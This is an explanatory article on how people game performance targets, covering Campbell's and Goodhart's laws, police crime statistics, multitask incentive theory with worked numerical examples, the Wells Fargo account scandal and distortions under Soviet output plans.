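# How people game performance targets in bureaucracies and planned economies

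## What performance targets are and what Campbell's law says

A performance target is a required level of some number, with a reward or penalty attached. Governments, armies, firms and school systems set targets to steer work that they cannot watch directly. People who have to meet a target often find ways to raise the number without serving the target's purpose. Social scientists have collected examples since the mid-twentieth century, and one of the best known comes from American police work.

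In the 1960s many police departments judged their detectives by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police have solved. In a 1966 book, the criminologist Jerome Skolnick described how detectives could raise the rate without catching more criminals. An officer could leave a complaint unrecorded, or record it only once the crime was solved, and nobody outside the department kept a list of complaints to compare. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the lighter the sentence. *The Effect of the Police on Crime* describes the practice that allowed police to count such admitted offenses as cleared. According to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who retold the story in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not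 committed the extra crimes.

Suppose a precinct receives 100 burglary complaints and solves 20, a clearance rate of 20 percent. If officers leave 20 of the unsolved complaints unrecorded, the rate becomes 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. If one burglar already in custody then admits to 12 of the recorded unsolved burglaries, it becomes 32 out of 80, or 40 percent. The rate has doubled without another burglar going to jail. The practice also harms some suspects. Rothstein (2008), in *Holding Accountability to Account*, a review of incentive schemes across public services, points out that a suspect who admits only to the crime he was arrested for typically gets a harsher penalty than one who admits to more.

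The clearance rate is an *indicator*, a number that stands in for something harder to observe, such as how good detectives are at solving crimes. Other writers call it a metric or a proxy. It becomes a *target* when someone requires a certain level of it and attaches consequences. The *principal* sets the target, and the *agent* has to meet it. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does. A detective, for example, knows which complaints were never recorded. One person can be both principal and agent, like a police chief who answers to the mayor and sets quotas for the detectives. *Gaming* means improving the indicator, with or without lying, in ways that do not serve the purpose behind it or that harm that purpose.

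### Gaming, error and real improvement

An indicator can also change because the work improved or because someone started counting differently. Neither is gaming, but all three can look alike to someone who sees only the figures.

Crime figures leave a lot of room for error. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, followed a crime statistic through seven stages: something happens, someone notices, someone tells the police, an officer decides whether it was a crime and which one, a superior sometimes reviews that decision, the department fits it into one of the FBI's categories, and the total comes out. Ideally only the first stage would affect the total, but every later stage adds its own variation. A national survey they cite found that about a third of robberies and two-thirds of burglaries never reached the police. When a reforming chief made Chicago's bookkeeping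 more honest, recorded larcenies rose from about 10,000 a year to about 30,000, which made the city look worse. Campbell had observed, as Rothstein recounts, that the Chicago police of the 1950s systematically failed to record complaints, presumably to look more effective.

A sign of gaming is that errors start to favor the people being measured when the stakes rise. Richard Nixon proposed Washington, D.C., as a model city for law enforcement during his 1968 campaign, and later made cutting crime there a priority. At the time, the FBI's index of serious crime included a theft only if the goods were worth $50 or more. Officers had to estimate the value of goods they could not see, and owners might have reason to exaggerate, so honest estimates would fall on both sides of $50. After Nixon made crime in the city a priority, its index fell, but Rothstein reports that the number of larcenies valued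 at about $49 rose. Any one valuation of $49 is defensible, but a growing number just below the threshold is hard to explain by chance. Rothstein says the attention may also have improved policing somewhat, but that it is difficult to tell.

Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, reported that Washington's inspector general had examined police crime data from 2015 through 2025 and found that controls had broken down badly. The inspector general traced classification errors to the closing in 2013 of an independent unit that reviewed the figures, and did not indicate fraud or intent. Two months earlier, Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) had described an internal police investigation which found that at least 15 high-ranking officials may have helped to manipulate the numbers. Supervisors reportedly pressed officers to record thefts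 as "taking property without a right", a misdemeanor. Both findings can be true, because careless and deliberate misclassifications look the same in the file when nobody independent rereads the reports.

### Campbell's two laws

Campbell specialized in research methods, and most of his paper, which he first presented at a conference in Hungary in 1974, is about how to find out whether social programs work. The paper is famous for a passage of about five pages in which he states what he calls two pessimistic laws, "at least for the U.S. scene". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that the same use makes the indicator more likely to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Later writers treat the two laws as one, *Campbell's law*.

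The two can come apart, and it is worth keeping them separate.

Campbell's most interesting example of a corrupted number compares Chicago's vote counts with its census. The city's elections had elaborate precautions against fraud, while the census had few, and those were easy to evade. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always had reason to tamper with them. Until shortly before he wrote, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions; for decades politicians had even neglected their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each one. This is his only American example that bears directly on the word "more" in the law, because it compares a heavily used number with a lightly used one. But it is a single comparison, and elections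 and censuses differ in many other ways. Campbell also says the main effect of Nixon's campaign against crime was to corrupt the crime figures, as police left offenses unrecorded or classified them as less serious.

A target can corrupt the work even when nobody falsifies the figures. When managers at a public employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick interviews that placed few people in jobs. When managers rated them by the number of people placed, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as creaming. Every interview and placement they counted could have been genuine. This evidence is slightly stronger than a bare anecdote because the distortion changed when the measure did.

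Schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, using teaching machines and individual instruction, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, which corrupted both the scores and the teaching. They argued that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that one test, and that they had delivered it. This defense has some merit, because the schools had indeed written the goal that way. Campbell replied that a test can be a valuable sign of achievement when teachers aim at general competence, but that it loses this value and distorts the teaching once the score becomes the goal. Later research on schools has tested that claim much more rigorously.

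The Vietnam body count began as an attempt to measure enemy casualties honestly. Early estimates were impossible to verify and unbelievably large, so the American military switched to a deliberately conservative figure, counting only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to rate individual battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside, or instead of, holding territory. Rothstein adds that officers inflated the totals and entered dead civilians as enemy dead, and that leaders in Washington read the high numbers as a sign that they were winning. Campbell went further and blamed the count for the massacre of Vietnamese villagers by American soldiers at My Lai, but he offers no evidence about what moved the soldiers there, so that claim should carry little weight. The stronger lesson is that a more careful definition did not keep the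 count accurate once careers depended on it.

Campbell wrote that he took his evidence seriously "although it is predominantly anecdotal". People also noticed these cases because they had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often an indicator stays reliable under heavy use. Campbell himself named two indicators, the census and the cost-of-living index, that seemed relatively immune. His "law" is best read as a tendency with a plausible cause. He suspected that it applied outside America too, since a large literature described the same problem in Soviet factories.

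Campbell supported measuring social programs, though opponents of school testing have often cited him as a critic of measurement. In the same paper, he called for many more randomized trials of these programs and complained that administrators resisted having them evaluated. He wanted evaluators to judge policies and refuse to judge individual people, partly on moral grounds and partly, he admitted, out of cowardice, because staff whose careers are at stake can sabotage the study. He called the corruption of indicators one of the major problems to solve for evaluation to be meaningful, proposed some safeguards, and closed by saying that the overall picture was less gloomy than he had made it seem.

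### Earlier observers and Goodhart's version

Campbell took the employment office example from the sociologist Peter Blau's *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). Rothstein summarizes Blau's full account, in which the agency responded to the problems with counting interviews by adding seven more indicators, among them referrals, placements and the ratio of placements to interviews. It also forbade supervisors to base more than 40 percent of an employee's rating on numbers. Blau thought this largely solved the problem, but some of it remained. When a factory laid workers off temporarily and was bound to recall them, interviewers would "refer" them to the jobs they already had and record them as placements.

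V. F. Ridgway surveyed such cases in a 1956 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. He found problems with single measures, multiple measures, and composites that weight several measures into one score. With multiple measures, as Martin explains in a summary of the article, employees have to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A composite sets the weights in advance, but one used by the US Air Force still led to antagonism between crews and distorted communication. Ridgway's most quoted point, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, is that people tend to treat even a measure meant purely for information as defining what matters in their job. If he was right, an indicator can change behavior before anyone makes it a target.

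Goodhart's law, the better known of the two, came from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of it that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 made some decline unsurprising, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a regular pattern in the statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside, based on limited observation. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because a measure that looked steadiest partly by luck will tend to look less steady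 afterwards.

*Goodhart's law* is now usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 rewording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe that people use the term so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous, and that Campbell's law arguably came first. Campbell had certainly published an early form of his law by 1969, in a warning quoted by Seidman and Couzens about politically motivated changes in record keeping.

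Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe different failures. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities. A central bank can measure the money supply perfectly and still find that it no longer predicts inflation because banks and borrowers have changed their habits, even if none of them is cheating or being judged on the total. Campbell's concerns people who are held accountable for a number they can influence, and it also covers the damage to their work, which Goodhart's remark does not address. Campbell's law therefore fits detectives, teachers and factory managers better. Goodhart's entry adds that authorities often want to show they have met the targets they set, and may ignore manipulation they see among the people they regulate.

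### Three ways to respond to a target

Apart from doing the job better, agents in these cases respond in three main ways.

Agents shift effort toward what the principal measures and away from what the principal does not. The employment office did this, and so do bus drivers in Santiago, Chile. Many companies there pay drivers per passenger, hoping that a driver close behind another bus will slow down and let people gather at the stops. Rothstein reports that this does shorten waits, since the typical wait is 13 percent longer where drivers earn a flat wage. But many drivers on the incentive contract speed up to overtake the bus in front, and they have 67 percent more accidents per mile. The passenger counts are accurate, so an audit of them would find nothing wrong.

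People can game a target by timing or sorting cases around a cut-off. Ridgway described investigators with a quota of eight cases a month who turned to quick, easy cases near the end of the month and let urgent ones wait. In the 1980s and 1990s, American job-training agencies were rewarded based on whether trainees had work when they left the program, and an agency could set the leaving date anywhere within 90 days of the end of training. Agencies recorded some trainees as leaving as soon as they found a job and delayed the leaving date for those without one. They also postponed spring leaving dates until the next financial year if the reward would be larger. Each record can be accurate, so the gaming is visible only when too many cases fall just on the right side of the cut-off.

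They also falsify reports, as police do when they leave complaints unrecorded and as military officers did when they counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers. Because the record itself is wrong, a principal can catch the falsification if someone else holds a second record to compare it with. The $49 larceny is hard to classify as sorting or falsifying, because only the police officer knows whether the figure was an honest guess.

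## Why rewarding a measure can reduce what it was meant to measure

Economists who studied pay long treated a job as a single task. On that view, a bigger reward for results brings more effort, and the main reason to limit the reward is that results also depend on luck, which workers don't want to affect their income. That view didn't explain why employers pay most people a fixed wage, even where they can measure output well and workers would respond to a bonus. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offered the explanation that most jobs contain several tasks, and a reward for one changes how much effort workers put into the others. The same reasoning explains why staff at the employment office Blau studied rushed interviews once managers started counting them.

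### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Commercial construction contracts often include a bonus for finishing on time. Home remodeling contracts rarely do, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to what else the customer can check. A company putting up a standard building can specify and monitor its quality, while a homeowner can see whether the contractor finished by June but has no good way to measure care over details, courtesy or helpful advice.

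Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of this case assumes that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee, because work is pleasant enough up to a point, and that the contractor finds an hour of work equally burdensome on either task. Under a fixed fee, the contractor therefore has no reason to prefer one task and is willing to divide the hours as the homeowner wishes. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the contractor spends every hour on speed, because time spent on care earns nothing extra. If a job done without any care is worthless, the bonus destroys the job's value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed fee is best here, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

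That result is extreme because the two tasks compete for exactly the same hours. For tasks that compete less closely, the article gives a formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task when nobody can measure the other one. Without random error in the measure, it comes to:

best rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the principal's gain from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the agent's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose a unit of either kind is worth 1 and the agent drops 0.6 units of unmeasured effort for each unit of measured effort added. The best rate is then 0.4, well below the measured work's own value of 1. If the unmeasured work is worth twice as much, the formula gives −0.2, so the principal would like to penalize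 good results. Agents can usually make their own results look worse without extra effort, so a penalty would achieve nothing and the best rate is zero. If the tasks instead make each other easier, the fraction is negative and the reward should be stronger than B₁.

A principal who wants more of the unmeasured work can therefore pay less for the work that competes with it. Holmström (2016) adds in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that it may be best not to reward even a perfectly accurate measure. The principal can also split the job, giving one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and someone else the rest.

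Some patterns in business fit this theory. In the American electronics industry, firms tended to use salaried salespeople where individual performance was hard to measure, and independent agents on commission where it was easier. Franchisees of hamburger chains paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept what was left after costs, while managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees will look after their restaurants because they also own the long-term value, whereas a manager on a large bonus might let the restaurant deteriorate. These comparisons are suggestive, but firms choose their pay systems for many reasons, so an experiment is a better test.

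### A test with secret inspectors

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment at five factories making clocks, alarms and GPS devices in the Chinese province of Fujian. The 126 workers in the experiment packed products or did simple assembly. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked the quality of no more than 5 percent of the units and did not note who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced it to its maker.

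After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. Workers produced about 16 percent more with the bonus than with encouragement alone, but their average defect rate was also higher, at 1.6 percent of all possible errors compared with 1.2 percent. When the researchers compared each worker's hours with that worker's own record, they estimated a much larger increase in the defect rate, 72 percent. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, which makes percentage changes hard to estimate precisely, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

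The loss of quality came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Under the bonus, they produced 29 percent more and their defect rate nearly doubled. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only about 4 percent more, with no clear change in defects. They may already have been working near their limit, but the factories were not assigned to pay systems at random, so other differences may explain part of the contrast.

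Output still rose after the researchers subtracted the defects. The experiment supports the claim that workers shift effort away from what nobody checks, but it does not show that the factories would have been better off without the bonus, which depends on how much a faulty clock costs them.

Earlier tests had given mixed results, often finding little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues suspect that workers in many of those studies knew their employer could see the quality of their work, even if it did not affect their pay. Consistent with this, an earlier experiment by two of the researchers in one of the same factories found that a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality in tasks where managers could observe it. In other studies, employers penalized poor work. For example, an American company that paid workers for each windshield they installed made them redo faulty installations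 at their own expense. An employer who can see the neglected work, or make the worker pay for it, can offer a stronger incentive.

### When raising the measure adds no value

An agent can also raise the measure by doing extra things that add no value, as detectives did when they persuaded burglars to confess to other people's crimes. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that basing pay on a measure that differs from the principal's real objective generally produces less than the best possible result, even if the agent does not mind risk. He also showed that the size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

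A measure is a useful target if the things people can do to raise it also raise the value it is meant to track. A good correlation between the two in past data is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the data may come from a time when nobody had a reason to try ways of raising the measure that don't raise the value.

A bank ran into this problem when it experimented with moving some of its loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*). The final version of the study, *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018), reports that these officers made 31 percent more loans and that the average loan was 15 percent larger. The default rate rose by 24 percent, although the approved borrowers looked no worse on paper. The bank's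 statistical model for predicting defaults also stopped working. The officers had begun to give more weight to the recorded facts about an applicant, and the same facts now indicated a riskier loan. The 2014 version also reports that bad loans were more common among those made at the end of the month.

### A worked example

In a simple case from Holmström's lecture, an agent can raise such a measure through real work or through what Holmström calls "manipulation", and the principal values only the real work. If we add two numbers to this case, one for how much harm the manipulation does and one for how hard it is to do, we can calculate when a reward backfires.

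Let *a* be the amount of real work and *g* the amount of gaming. The measure counts both equally, so M = a + g. The true value is V = a − hg, where *h* is the harm done by each unit of gaming. The principal pays β for each unit of M. The agent's burden is a²/2 + kg²/2, so each further unit of either activity adds more burden than the one before. A high *k* means that gaming is difficult, perhaps because it takes skill, risks detection or troubles the agent's conscience.

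The agent adds real work until the next unit costs as much as it earns. That unit costs *a* and earns β, so *a* = β. The next unit of gaming costs *kg* and also earns β, so *g* = β/*k*. A stronger incentive therefore increases both real work and gaming.

The pay moves money from the principal to the agent. Their joint gain is V minus the agent's cost, which the principal has to cover or the agent will leave. With h = 0.5 and k = 2, the agent does half as much gaming as real work. V is then 0.75β and the agent's cost is 0.75β², so the joint gain is 0.75β − 0.75β².

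| β | Real work *a* | Gaming *g* | Measure M | True value V | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.047 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.563 | 0.422 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The net gain is highest at β = 0.5. If the principal then doubles the reward to 1, the measure doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 and the policy looks like a great success. True value also doubles, but the cost quadruples and the net gain falls to zero. With a perfect measure, the principal could get one unit of real work and no gaming, for a net gain of 0.5, more than twice what the best reward on this measure achieves.

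If gaming is easier, with k = 0.5, the agent does twice as much gaming as real work, and the harm from the gaming exactly cancels the value of the work. The net gain is −1.5β², so the principal does best to offer no reward. If gaming is easier still, with k = 0.25, true value is −β. Any reward then pushes true value below zero, while the measure rises by five units for every unit of real work.

In general the best reward is β = (k − h)/(k + 1), or zero if *h* is at least as large as *k*. A fairly strong incentive can still be best when gaming is harmful but very difficult or, up to a point, when it is easy but harmless. With h = 0 and k = 1, for example, the best β is still 0.5, because the gaming wastes effort but does no other damage. In practice, a principal who knew *h* and *k* well enough to use the formula would probably not need such a poor measure.

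In this example, M is an exact count of what the agent did, with no random error, so counting more carefully would change nothing unless the new count excluded the gaming. β need not be money, since Holmström points out that the hope of promotion distorts effort in much the same way as a bonus. This matters for public officials because few of them earn a commission.

### Many agents, and why firing the worst may not help much

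Suppose an organization has 100 agents, all with h = 0.5 and β = 1. For 90 of them *k* is 2, and for the other 10, who find gaming easier, it is 0.5. Every agent does one unit of real work, so their scores differ only because of gaming. The ten who find gaming easier score 3 each and contribute nothing, because their gaming cancels their work. The other 90 score 1.5 each and contribute 0.75. A higher reward raises both M and V for each of the 90, but a manager who promotes by score will promote the ten who contribute least.

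The manager could replace the ten easy gamers with ordinary agents, or keep everyone and halve the reward.

| Policy | Total gaming | Total measure | Total true value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, everyone stays | 65 | 165 | 67.5 | −15 |
| β = 1, ten worst replaced | 50 | 150 | 75 | 0 |
| β = 0.5, everyone stays | 32.5 | 82.5 | 33.75 | 13.1 |

Replacing the worst offenders removes less than a quarter of the gaming, because the other 90 people each do a moderate amount. It also lowers the total score, which makes the organization look worse. Halving the reward does more good, and nobody loses a job. But it lowers the total score much further, so a manager who answers to someone else for that score will not want to do it.

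This depends on how widely the gaming is spread. If the ten worst had a *k* of 0.05, they would do 20 units each, and replacing them would remove about 80 percent of the total. An organization that finds gaming should therefore check whether it has a few extreme cases or many mild ones.

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, seems to have got this question wrong. According to Holmström, it gave branch managers strong incentives to sell existing customers more products and measured their performance daily. As the bank tightened the sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorized accounts at up to 2.1 million. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. Holmström thinks the damage to the bank's reputation cost far more, so in the terms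 of the example, *h* was very large.

Wells Fargo responded mainly by firing people. It dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016, according to KQED. Several board members said they had left a May 2015 presentation believing the number was between 200 and 300, mostly in southern California (Fortune, 2017), which would have pointed to a local problem with a few dishonest branches. The bank's independent directors put most of the blame on senior management in their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). They wrote that the bank had punished rule-breakers without asking what motivated them, and that "Effect was confused with cause" (quoted in 6abc, *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation*).

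The directors were under criticism for their own inaction, so they had some reason to blame the managers. Slow detection could also explain part of the long run of dismissals. But when a bank fires thousands of people for the same kind of offense over five years, the job itself is probably part of the problem. MIT Sloan reports that Holmström told an audience that such employees are not evil, but face expectations so high that they feel they have to manufacture results to keep their jobs.

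### Agents who care about the purpose

The agent in the example cares only about pay and effort, but teachers, nurses and police officers often care about their work for its own sake, so many of them may not behave this way. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, sort public servants into four types, only two of which game targets. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" do not volunteer their failures but do not manipulate the figures. "Reactive gamers" share the principal's goals but game the target if they have a reason and an opportunity, and "rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing.

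To include such motives in the example, suppose the agent also values the purpose itself and treats each unit of V as worth *s*. Real work rises to β + s, and gaming falls to (β − sh)/k, or to zero if that number is negative. With h = 0.5, an agent with s = 0.4 games only when β exceeds 0.2. An agent with s = 1 does the ideal amount of real work without a reward, and a bonus only leads this agent to put in extra effort that exceeds the value of the added results.

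The objection is therefore partly right. In this model, professional ethics can prevent gaming while the reward is modest, but under a strong enough reward even an agent who sincerely cares about the purpose may game the measure. Ethics also strengthen the case for weak incentives, because agents who care will do much of the work anyway. The factory experiment offers some support for this. Among workers on a flat wage, the encouraging letter raised output by about a fifth over the baseline, and the researchers found no clear rise in defects once they compared workers with their own earlier records. They call this a Hawthorne effect, in which people work harder because they feel someone is paying attention to them, so the result doesn't prove that the workers cared about clocks.

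Holmström cites two firms that used aggressive piece rates and still got good work, the windshield company Safelite and the welding equipment maker Lincoln Electric. Both had to change other parts of the organization to avoid the usual problems. These firms show that a strong incentive can work if the employer also makes gaming difficult or penalizes it.

The example leaves out several other things that could increase or reduce gaming. It treats *k* as fixed, but real agents learn new tricks and may lose their scruples as they watch colleagues succeed. It assumes each agent acts alone, but people who cover for one another can make gaming safer for the whole group. Its reward rises smoothly with the measure, whereas many real targets have a cut-off, so the unit that reaches it is worth a great deal and the next is worth nothing. It also covers only one period, so agents don't have to worry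 that a good result will bring a harder target next year.

The principal in the example also never has to ask the agents for information to set the reward. Holmström learned early how much trouble asking can cause. At 23 he was a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, collecting data for a huge mathematical model that would tell headquarters where to invest. The factory managers wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. After some months he concluded that he could not trust the data and recommended that the company drop the project.

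## How Soviet output targets distorted production

Holmström could advise Ahlstrom to drop its planning model when he found that he could not trust the factories' figures, but Soviet planners could not drop theirs. From the late 1920s the Soviet state replaced most market dealings between industrial firms with instructions, and the planners who wrote these instructions depended on figures from the managers who had to carry them out. Since 1991 historians have been able to compare older accounts of this system with the planners' own files.

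### From the Politburo to the factory

The Politburo, the small committee at the head of the Communist Party, set the overall priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. A minister was therefore both an agent, who carried out the planners' orders, and a principal, who gave orders to the factories. Harrison (2010) explains in *Forging Success* that most officials and managers owed their rewards and reputations to the ratio of their output to the plan.

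Planners started with a few key products, such as steel, coal, oil and electricity, for which they could set targets in tons or kilowatt-hours. A machinery plant, however, might make many different things. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison, 1998), a study of the archives of the planning commission and the statistical office, reports tens of thousands of industrial products, far more than planners could follow one by one. To give a single target to a factory that made both lathes and pumps, planners had to add up its output in rubles, the only common unit. According to *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006), even the Politburo's most important figures, the annual investment plan and the defense budget, were sums in rubles.

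A factory can meet a target set in rubles by raising its prices. From 1928 to 1950 planners tried to prevent this by valuing output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". But someone had to make up a 1926/27 price for every product introduced later. An earlier system based on 1913 prices had the same defect. One commentator complained that it required estimating what it would have cost in 1913 to make things that nobody had yet invented.

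Combining products into a single target also left many decisions to the factory. A manager with an output target of 10 million rubles could choose which pumps to make, in which sizes, and how carefully to make them.

### What a missed plan cost the manager

For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry. Harrison cites Berliner's finding that a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 percent.

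For example, a director with a basic salary of 1,000 rubles a month and a bonus of 300 for meeting the plan would earn 1,300 rubles at 100 percent of the plan but only 1,000 at 99 percent. A director heading for 98 percent has a strong incentive to find the last two points. One heading for 80 percent gets no bonus for reaching 90, and may do better to save some half-finished goods to finish next month. This threshold effect makes results cluster at or just above 100 percent.

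A director who met the plan also earned the loyalty of colleagues, who shared in the gains. Repeated failure could lead to a reprimand or a worse post. The state would not let a factory go bankrupt, and dismissal was a weak threat because labor was so scarce, but a bad enough shortfall could bring in the police. Managers needed to meet the plan whether they wanted promotion or wanted to "sleep peacefully".

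### Choosing products to suit the unit

In *An Economic History of the USSR* (1969), the British economist Alec Nove collected cases in which the unit used to measure output affected what enterprises produced. A ton of thin steel sheet takes more rolling than a ton of thick sheet, so a mill with a target in tons risked missing it whenever it accepted an order for thin sheet. As a result, Soviet sheet steel was too heavy. Trucking firms with targets in ton-kilometers sent vehicles on useless journeys. In 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about heavy chandeliers, which factories made because their plans were in tons, and about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way to fulfill a furniture plan in rubles. The economist Michael Ellman described a maker of chemical equipment that avoided switching to better models because they weighed less.

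Nove called his examples "semi-anecdotal". He, Berliner and David Granick, who wrote *The Red Executive* (1960), had to rely largely on the Soviet press and émigrés. Censors let through the press reports that suited current policy, and the émigrés often knew of events only at second hand. The examples show that these distortions happened, but not what share of output they affected.

The best-known example, the story of a Soviet nail factory, may never have happened. The factory makes only tiny nails when its target is a number of nails, and only enormous ones when the target is a weight. A cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954, shows a gigantic nail hanging from cranes. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the manager replies that the main thing is that they have fulfilled the nail plan. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported the switch from small nails to large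 ones as fact and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. *Newsweek* may have picked up a joke that was already going around, or the cartoonist may have exaggerated a real case. Without a record from the factory, the story is best used as an illustration. *Krokodil* was an official publication and regularly printed such jokes. Klinova and Trofimov (2017) found that its negative portrayals of economic managers between 1953 and 1964 focused most on conduct that harmed the state, such as mismanagement and bureaucracy.

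Targets in rubles produced less comical distortions, which are better documented in the archives. In some industries, planners valued several grades of the same product at one average price, so a factory could meet its target with less effort by making more of the lowest grade. Managers rarely admitted to doing this, but Harrison found that they complained about the bonuses they lost by making the better grades.

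New products gave factories more room to inflate their output figures. In the early years a factory itself set the "unchanged" plan price of a new product, based on its costs in the first months of production, when volumes were low and costs high. Suppose that an old machine costs 400 rubles to make and has a plan price of 500. A new machine costs 1,000 rubles at first, which becomes its plan price, but after a year it too costs only 400. To fulfill a plan of 1 million rubles, the factory can then make 2,000 old machines, at a cost of 800,000 rubles, or 1,000 new ones, at a cost of 400,000. The factory gained just as much if the new machine was no better than the old one. Berliner called the practice of relaunching an old product with trivial changes "simulated innovation". Harrison found no direct evidence of it before 1950, though he did find the pricing problem that made it profitable.

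Inflated prices for new products made output look as if it was growing faster than it was. Harrison and Kim estimate this hidden inflation by comparing official growth rates with those of the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which tried to strip it out. These are some of the annual rates for 1951 to 1987:

| Branch | Official growth (%) | CIA estimate (%) | Hidden inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
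| Machinery | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Chemicals | 10.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Light industry | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Electric power | 8.9 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Fuels | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

Over 36 years, machinery output grew about 46-fold at the official rate and about sevenfold at the CIA's rate. Experts dispute the CIA's methods, so the exact gaps between official and CIA figures are uncertain. But the gap is widest in machinery, where models changed often, and almost vanishes in fuels such as coal, where the product stayed the same. This is the pattern one would expect if factories were exploiting new products.

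### Neglected quality, rushes and hidden reserves

A customer who receives a machine can check its size, weight and power immediately, but learns only later how long it lasts and how much energy it uses. Soviet records commonly left out the qualities that show up in use. Customers had little power to insist on them, because goods were scarce and the state guaranteed the factory its sales. Harrison reports that the recorded qualities of Soviet machinery improved fairly steadily through the 1930s, while durability and similar qualities probably got worse during the first five-year plan (1928–32) and then recovered. The decline fits the multitask model, in which people put more effort into rewarded work and less into the rest, but the recovery suggests that the damage did not simply grow with time.

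Monthly targets also led to a rush at the end of each month, which Russians called *shturmovshchina*, or "storming". Supplies often came late, and output counted toward the bonus only if it was produced before the deadline. Workers put in overtime, and managers postponed repairs and relaxed inspection. The next month then began slowly, with tired workers and machines in need of maintenance, which made another rush likely. Berliner's informants said that managers also frequently "prolonged the day", misreporting real output from the first days of the new month as the old month's.

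Managers protected themselves against shortages by keeping more materials, workers and machine capacity than they needed. They called this margin *strakhovka*, or insurance. It made sense for each factory, since a missing bearing could stop an assembly line and cost everyone the bonus. But hoarding supplies in hidden stocks left less for other factories and made the shortages worse. Factories also employed *tolkachi*, or "pushers", who used personal connections to get supplies out of other plants.

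Much of this was illegal, but not all of it was gaming. Harrison writes that honest and dishonest managers alike had to know which rules to break to fulfill the plan. Harrison and Kim found that managers worked hard to extract unauthorized payments from customers, but surprisingly often spent the money on the factory rather than on themselves. A manager who bribed a supplier for a part that kept the line running was serving the plan's purpose, unlike one who kept 50 spare workers to make next year's target easy to meet. Their superiors often could not tell which kind of manager they had.

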